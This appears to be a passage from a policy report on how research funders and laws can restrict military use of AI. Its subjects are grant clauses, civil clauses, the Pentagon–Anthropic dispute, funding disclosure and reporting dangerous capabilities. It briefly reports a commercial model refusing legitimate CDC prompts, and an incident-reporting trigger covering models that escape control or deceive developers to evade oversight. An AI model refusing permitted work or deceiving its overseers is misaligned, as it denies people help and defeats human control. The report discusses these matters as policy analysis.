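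Most enforcement happens before the fund pays, through an ethics screening like Horizon Europe's but with some experts in defence ethics. The European Commission must reject ethically unacceptable proposals and write conditions for sensitive work into the funding agreement.

After a project, the fund's terms mainly concern who owns the results. A recipient must notify the Commission before transferring ownership of research results to an entity outside the participating countries, or granting such an entity an exclusive licence. If the transfer goes against the EU's security interests, the recipient must repay the support. For development projects, the duty to notify covers only transfers of ownership. Neither rule restricts exports of products that contain the results; member states control those exports.

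A company could therefore complete an eligible project on target recognition, then use its own money to put the software into a fully autonomous weapon. These repayment rules would not apply as long as ownership stayed in Europe. The exclusion is a precedent for refusing to fund certain work, but a poor model for controlling how the results of funded work are later used.

### Civil clauses in Germany and grants in Japan

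About 70 German universities have a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to avoid military research. Some clauses are stricter than others. In a 1986 resolution, the University of Bremen asked staff to refuse topics and money that could serve military purposes. Read literally, this wording covers nearly all of computer vision. The Technical University of Darmstadt commits its research to peaceful goals and civilian use, so whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, as it does under the EU's civilian-only rule.

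Universities set these rules for themselves, so the rules can restrict what a funder offers as well as what a researcher does. They are hard to enforce against an unwilling professor, because the German constitution protects freedom of research. Some legal scholars therefore regard a strict ban as unconstitutional, while supporters answer that a university may set its own mission.

A university can keep a civil clause, which limits its research to civilian uses, only as long as its state allows it, and state governments have moved in different directions. Bremen wrote a duty to adopt civil clauses into its university law. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped a similar requirement in 2019 and left the choice to universities. Bavaria prohibited civil clauses in 2024, and opponents challenged the law in the state's constitutional court in 2025.

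Japanese universities faced a similar choice in 2015, when the defence ministry began offering grants for basic research with possible defence uses. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, objected in 2017 that the ministry's officials would be too involved in managing the research. It reaffirmed its statements against military research and asked universities to review applications for such grants. Its statement wasn't binding, but many universities discouraged or barred their staff from applying. Applications from universities fell from 58 in 2015 to about a dozen in 2018, although the ministry had greatly increased the budget for the grants.

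The restraint did not last. In 2022 the council acknowledged that research with military potential was difficult to separate from other research, and by 2025 universities were submitting more than 100 applications a year. The fall and recovery in applications suggest that a shared norm can work without legal force as long as most universities follow it, but other things also changed, including Japan's view of its own security.

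### Buying DNA only from screened suppliers

Some US grant terms restrict what scientists buy with the money rather than what they do with the results. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. In 2024 the White House published a framework for such checks and told agencies to require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that follow it. To follow it, suppliers had to screen both the order and the customer.

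This kind of term is easier to enforce than a ban on misuse because an auditor can compare a laboratory's invoices with a list of suppliers that have declared compliance, without judging anyone's intentions. Suppliers also do most of the work of complying. However, a privately funded laboratory can buy elsewhere, and the framework let suppliers vouch for their own compliance.

The standard has been unsettled since May 2025, when President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed that deadline. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House again called for a purchasing rule for federally funded institutions, backed by enforcement instead of voluntary declarations.

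Trump's order also strengthened the penalties. Recipients must agree that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to use the False Claims Act to sue those who falsely certify compliance. The act allows damages of up to three times the government's loss. In the $400,000 example, tripling the repayment would raise the expected cost of a breach to $300,000. The order also allows a five-year ban from federal life-science money, which would deter most universities far more and which a foundation cannot impose.

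An AI funder could copy the method by requiring grantees to rent computing power only from providers that verify their customers. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule would catch few dangerous experiments, because a provider can't recognise one as readily as a DNA company can recognise a listed virus.

### Licences and company policies

A licence can extend limits to people who never signed the grant agreement. The 2022 licence for the BLOOM language model listed forbidden uses and required anyone who passed the model on to include the list. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military uses, but in 2024 it emerged that Chinese researchers, some at military institutions, had built ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta could object but had no way to take back a model they had already downloaded. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*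 (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT among military systems that developers have demonstrated.

Companies can also change their own limits, and since 2024 most changes have allowed more military use:

- **OpenAI** removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while keeping a ban on using its products to develop weapons.
- **Meta** opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024.
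- **Google** dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.
- **Anthropic** allowed national security customers to do more than commercial ones. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

A funder who relies on a company's published policy should therefore copy the wording it cares about into its own agreement.

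### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic kept its ban on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. It began using a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main record of what followed.

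In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

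The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide. A Pentagon spokesman said in February, according to the local radio station WFMD, that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be one the company wanted to prevent. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare.

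Hegseth objected that a supplier would gain a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends this view for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

According to the court record, Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the military had it. The Pentagon said Anthropic's leaders had told it to call them in real time if it needed an exception, but Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

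Unlike contractual limits, limits trained into a model can make it refuse a user's requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could be serious. A contractual limit avoids this risk because it does not stop the model from responding, but this also means the user can break it.

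### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public views. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. That concern applies more to limits trained into a model than to limits written into a contract.

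The majority judged the question of retaliation by the timing. In an extract quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges pointed out that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only when contract negotiations failed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the law didn't authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the free speech question.

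For anyone writing terms, the majority's reasoning is the more worrying of the two because, if it stands, a supplier that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential can lose more than the contract. Anthropic told the California court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the July 2025 agreement. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

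The outcome isn't final, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch.

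A term binds a stronger party only while that party needs the supplier. So far, Anthropic has kept its limits as company policy, but they have not restricted the Pentagon, which can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

A start-up could face the same problem if its foundation grant forbids autonomous weapons and it wants to sell AI services to the Pentagon under Hegseth's "any lawful use" provision. It would have to break one agreement, persuade the foundation to waive its term, or give up the sale.

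### A sample clause

The clause below is for the $400,000 grant on tamper-resistant image recognition. The ideas of a named exclusion and advance notice come from the European Defence Fund, and the clause adds an annual check.

> The Recipient will not use the Results, or license or sell them to others, to build or operate a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision on each attack. This does not restrict open publication, or work to detect or defend against such weapons. The Recipient will notify the Funder 30 days before selling the Results or granting an exclusive licence. For five years after the final payment, the Funder may ask once a year for a list of sales and licences. If the Recipient does not correct a breach within 60 days, the Funder may stop payment and reclaim up to the full grant.

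Applying the clause to particular cases shows where it is vague.

| Use of the results | Does the clause forbid it? |
| --- | --- |
| A drone that attacks radar stations without approval | Unclear, because people may be inside |
| Software that proposes human targets to an officer, who approves each in five seconds | Probably not, however little the officer checks |
| A drone that can attack people with or without approval | Unclear, if the buyer promises always to require approval |
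| An automatic gun that shoots down unmanned drones | No |
| An army's use of the published code | No |

Definitions of autonomous weapons have caused the same trouble elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a US definition that covers weapons able to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Critics consider it broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another definition requires a system to expand its abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude nearly every weapon in use.

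Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose judging a system by how it behaves. Their test covers systems that depend on machine learning, carry its particular risks (such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places), and contribute with some autonomy to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises them. It would cover the cases of both the approving officer and the switchable drone. But they designed it to decide which systems need extra oversight. Used as a ban, it would stop the team from making an existing targeting system less likely to mistake a school bus for a tank, which is arguably safety work.

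A simpler improvement is to replace "that selects and attacks" with "that is able to select and attack". This covers the switchable drone without banning every system that advises an officer. The funder could also attach the table to the agreement, with each "unclear" changed to "yes" or "no", so that both sides know what they have accepted.

The clause limiting later use is harder to enforce than to clarify. Its largest gap is published code, which anyone can use. Restricting publication would do more harm than good, because the team could no longer share a defence with the developers who need it. In the United States, the restriction could also end the project's exemption from export rules. An open-source licence can't close the gap, because the usual definition of open source forbids restrictions on fields of use.

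When a US agency pays for part of the work, the government normally gets a free licence to use any resulting invention, and a foundation's clause can't take that away. The annual list also doesn't show what a buyer does with the software. The clause mainly prevents the team from knowingly selling unpublished results to a maker of such weapons, which has some value, but much less than a donor might assume from reading it.

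Some of the burden would fall on people with no interest in weapons. University lawyers would have to review the clause, and a car company might refuse an exclusive licence that gives a foundation the right to ask questions. The five-year limit and the single annual request keep this manageable. Even that would be excessive for a $20,000 student grant, where the ban alone would be enough.

### The case against limiting later use

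Strict terms may send researchers to funders who impose none. Suppose ten teams could do the image recognition work and four refuse the clause. If a defence agency then funds those four, the foundation has kept its own money away from weapons, but the military has gained four teams whose safety work the foundation might have influenced. The foundation also has fewer teams to choose from, and the four that refused may include the best.

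How likely this is depends on what other funding is available. A group that depends on philanthropic grants would find it hard to avoid a term adopted by Coefficient Giving, the largest such funder, but the many safety researchers with other funding could ignore it. If several funders adopted the same clause, there would be fewer ways around it, and lawyers would not have to negotiate each version.

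Terms can also block uses that protect people. A broad civil clause could stop a university from helping to defend hospitals against drones or protect an army's medical records from hackers. Supporters of Bavaria's law argue that a democracy under threat shouldn't prevent its universities from contributing to its defence while rivals face no such limits. Beck and colleagues, who campaign against autonomous weapons, accept that some military work, such as automatic refuelling and navigation, is less controversial.

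An exception for defence solves only part of this problem. Software that helps an automatic gun recognise an incoming drone could also help a drone recognise a person, and armed forces usually describe both uses as defensive. A narrow ban on what the weapon may attack is easier to apply than a judgement about whether its owner is attacking or defending.

The objections are strongest against broad terms on early research, where nobody yet knows how the results will be used and they will be public anyway. They are weaker when a funder pays for a finished prototype with an identifiable buyer. In that case, the recipient controls what it sells, and the funder can name the use it wants to prevent and receive notice of a sale in time to object.

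## Disclosing funding sources and dangerous findings

Suppose the team with the $400,000 grant for tamper-resistant image recognition discovers a sticker that makes the software in several makes of car miss pedestrians. Readers of the team's paper need to know who funded the work, and the car makers need to know about the sticker, preferably before anyone else does. The team also has to decide what to publish and when. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as a single question about openness. The team could name its funder on the first day, warn the car makers the same week and hold back the sticker's design for a year.

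### Saying who paid

In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that universities and companies publish rules for keeping their civilian AI research independent. Each institution would disclose its military funding and affiliations, and promise to separate civilian from military staff, models, computing infrastructure and money. Students would do classified work only if they chose to. According to the proposal, many institutions once had such declarations but have quietly moved away from them.

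The main worry is that security interests will come to determine what a department publishes, whom it hires and which foreign partners it works with. There is also a legal danger, because under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target. It is unclear how this applies to AI models or shared computing centres.

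Disclosure is easier than separation, the other half of the proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to give up military ties. One of the proposal's authors, for example, worked at the US Army War College, and the first page discloses this. Separating the money achieves little if both groups use the same computing cluster, and separating models is nearly impossible once anyone can download them. At a university as dependent on defence money as Carnegie Mellon, full separation could mean splitting whole departments.

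An institution's declaration also doesn't show who paid for a particular paper, so readers depend on the acknowledgements. In Widder and colleagues' paper on military funding, one author acknowledged military money that partly supported his work but wasn't tied to that project. A rule covering only project funding wouldn't have required him to disclose it.

The best evidence on whether acknowledgements are complete comes from outside AI, because checking them requires a list of papers that a funder is known to have supported. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) lists three such checks. Among papers supported by Australia's medical research council, 75 percent named any funder, compared with 73 percent for a European Union programme and 53 percent for Dutch climate programmes.

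Databases also miss some of the funding that authors do report. Grassano and colleagues read the acknowledgements of 7,510 British cancer papers and compared them with Web of Science, a large bibliographic database. It had funding data for about 93 percent of the papers that acknowledged a funder, but in about 32 percent of cases it didn't list the funders correctly. If these rates held elsewhere, the database would show a funder for only 49 to 70 of every 100 funded papers. It may have improved since. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) reports hand checks that found missed funding in 24 of 150 papers from 2009 but only eight of 150 from 2018.

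Gnewuch and Ruas found no recorded funder for 40 percent of AI conference papers. The share was 53 percent at machine learning conferences and 27 percent at general AI conferences. A blank entry may mean that a paper had no outside funding or that its authors forgot to name the funder, so requiring authors to write "none" when that is true would help. Of the 891 published literature reviews examined in *Meta-research on key metrics of preregistered scoping reviews*, 29 percent stated that they had no funding and 15 percent gave no information. Even a complete list of funders would often lack the amounts, according to *Getting to the bottom of research funding*.

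Authors' employers matter as well as their grants. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 28 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and more than a third did in 2024. They suggest adding a conflict-of-interest statement to the submission form, which the association that runs the field's main conferences did not require. They cite nutrition research, where studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. That is a good reason to ask AI researchers about their ties, but it doesn't show that AI papers are equally biased. None of these studies measured how often AI researchers fail to disclose military funding, which is the gap that Simmons-Edler and colleagues most want to close.

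### Reporting a dangerous capability

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. A 2024 proposal, based partly on interviews with 66 experts, adapted this practice to AI models under the name coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It was meant for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and it has four steps:

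1. **A finder reports.** Finders include the developer's own staff, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. They describe the capability, the tests and any safeguards, but leave out the model's design and training methods, which a thief could use.
2. **A coordinator receives the report.** This would be a US government office with about 15 staff and $8 million a year, enough for 100 to 1,000 reports. It would check how urgent each report is.
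3. **The coordinator tells the defenders.** Each kind of danger would have a lead agency, such as the health department for biological weapons and the cybersecurity agency for hacking. Threats to hundreds of lives or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.
4. **The defenders act.** They might ask the developer to restrict the model, ask DNA suppliers to improve their screening, or use a model that is good at hacking to find and repair weaknesses in the power grid.

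All this has to happen before attackers learn of the capability and get hold of a model that has it, so secrecy is useful in the scheme only temporarily.

People who report dangerous findings face several risks. Employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements, and companies fear leaks of trade secrets. A tester who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. The proposal called for protection against retaliation, an exemption from freedom of information requests, and a reporting channel staffed by people who understand AI. Congress would have to provide some of these measures, because an office can't exempt people from criminal law by itself.

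The 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report some test results to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but President Trump revoked it. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), neither that bureau nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can now compel anyone to report AI incidents. The paper proposes a voluntary pilot with a similar system for passing reports from people who discover dangers to people who can defend against them.

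California has gone further with SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

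Under California's law, the state may, but doesn't have to, pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents, and the reports are exempt from public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature. The law gives employees who report safety violations extra protection as whistleblowers.

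The main weakness of SB 53's incident reporting is that most reports are due only after harm. For example, a model escaping its developer's control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies only one trigger that doesn't depend on confirmed harm, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. That trigger excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A company whose tests show that its model could help someone make a pathogen would therefore usually have no incident to report. The European Union's AI Act has much the same problem.

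Another part of SB 53 may provide some early warning. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that developers have a lot of discretion over what to include.

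New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act uses California's definition of an incident, so reports will come faster but won't be required at an earlier stage of danger. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers France and Germany.

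Companies' own promises can apply before any harm occurs, but they are loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, under which the company would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The evaluation gave this commitment half marks because it used words such as "may" and "aim to".

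The university team with the sticker has no duty under any of these rules, since it doesn't develop advanced general-purpose models. Unless its funder requires it to tell the car makers about the sticker, the team can decide whether to do so.

### Deciding what to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this a staged release. Two students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that an attacker could do the same. Other critics also used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would find out anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

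Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this reasoning works for software because software flaws are easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and spreads over the internet. Many misuses of AI instead exploit social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the way people recognise each other by voice.

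To judge a publication, Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without it and whether they could use it. People who can apply a result but couldn't discover it themselves gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists and what resources it would take to spread it.

The answers to the last two questions can determine whether publishing reduces or increases the damage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a few criminals already know a trick and do $1 million of damage a month. Without publication, defenders will take 24 months to discover it, so the damage will total $24 million. Publication triples the damage to $3 million a month. If a complete patch follows after one month, the total is $3 million, which is $21 million less than without publication. If the defence takes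 six months and then stops only half the attacks, the total over the same 24 months is 6 × 3 + 18 × 1.5, or $45 million, which is $21 million more than without publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that someone else will publish the result soon anyway, because every team could use it and the field would then hold nothing back. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a conference or a large funder, which can influence many teams, but it is less convincing for a single researcher who cannot stop the others and may lose a promotion by waiting. For military uses of AI, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that institutions could delay publication until someone has assessed the risk, instead of leaving restraint to individuals.

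A team can also release only part of its work. The middle column is based on Shevlane and Dafoe, and the last column shows how their reasoning applies to the sticker.

| Part of the work | Who gains most from its release | What the team might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The basic insight | Skilled groups that would not have had the idea | Publish once the car makers have had time to respond |
| Code that designs stickers | Less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper | Share with car makers and vetted researchers |
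| A trained model | People who can't afford to train one | Hold back until most cars have an update |
| A tool that detects stickers | Defenders, but also attackers who test their stickers against it | Give to car makers first |

The last row reflects a result from Grover, a model that other researchers built to write fake news for study. When they filtered its articles with a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, so publishing a defence can also help attackers.

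Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in "a significant fraction of cases". They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that slightly harms security could still be worth publishing. They disclose funding from Open Philanthropy.

Their evidence is a set of examples, and later experience supports only part of the argument. The ChatBIT case confirms that a release is permanent, but not that the release did more harm than good. AI that finds flaws in software is closer to the computer security case, since programmers can patch what it finds. Even there, publishing the flaws once they are patched is safer than releasing the model, which could find new ones. Attacks prevented by withholding a paper are very hard to count, so the case for staged release still rests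 mainly on reasoning.

### Clauses for the three duties

The foundation could add these terms to the $400,000 grant:

Each publication will name every source of money, computing time, data and model access for the work, and any military or company funding its authors received in the previous three years, or state that there was none. If the Recipient finds a weakness or capability of a kind listed in Annex A, it will report it within 72 hours to the maker of the affected system and to the contact named in the annex. It will also tell the Funder that it has reported, without giving technical details. The Funder will not penalise anyone for an honest report. Before releasing code, data or a model that could enable harm through such a weakness or capability, the Recipient will write one page on who gains from each part. The Recipient makes the final decision on release. It will not accept terms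 from another funder that prevent it from doing any of this, unless the Funder agrees.

The foundation would have to fill in Annex A carefully. A vague list would lead cautious teams to report everything and others to report nothing, and no US agency is an obvious contact for every kind of danger. For the sticker, the annex could name the car makers' security teams and the road safety regulator.

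The third clause deliberately gives the foundation no veto. If a funder can block publication, the team could lose its exemption from US export rules, and the funder may know less about the risk than the researchers do. The drawback is that a careless team can write its page and publish everything the next day. The foundation can read the page afterwards and take it into account when the team next applies.

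### When a defence funder wants secrecy

Military funding doesn't always conflict with these clauses. DARPA, for example, planned to let GARD teams publish most of their results. But the sticker might also hide a tank. If a defence agency paid for part of the work and classified the result, the team could have trouble with every clause, because it might be unable to name the agency, warn the car makers or publish anything, even a defence.

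The agency's case is strongest on publication. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them. An army also has little to gain from publishing where its land mines are, because outsiders can't do much to improve their placement.

That reasoning doesn't justify keeping the discovery from the car makers, who can protect pedestrians without the public learning how the sticker works. The agency may still object, because any engineer who knows about the sticker could leak it, or because it wants to use the weakness against an enemy's vehicles. In that case, a private warning would deprive the agency of a weapon, and it is unlikely to agree to one once the team has made the discovery.

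The team should settle this before it accepts the agency's money. It can ask for written permission to name the agency, to warn the makers of affected civilian products within a fixed number of days, and to publish defences that reveal nothing about military systems. For work that is secret from the start, the agency could at least appoint an official with the right clearance who must pass warnings on. If the agency refuses, the foundation can follow the advice of Simmons-Edler and colleagues and pay for a separate civilian team, though that team may have to rediscover the sticker.
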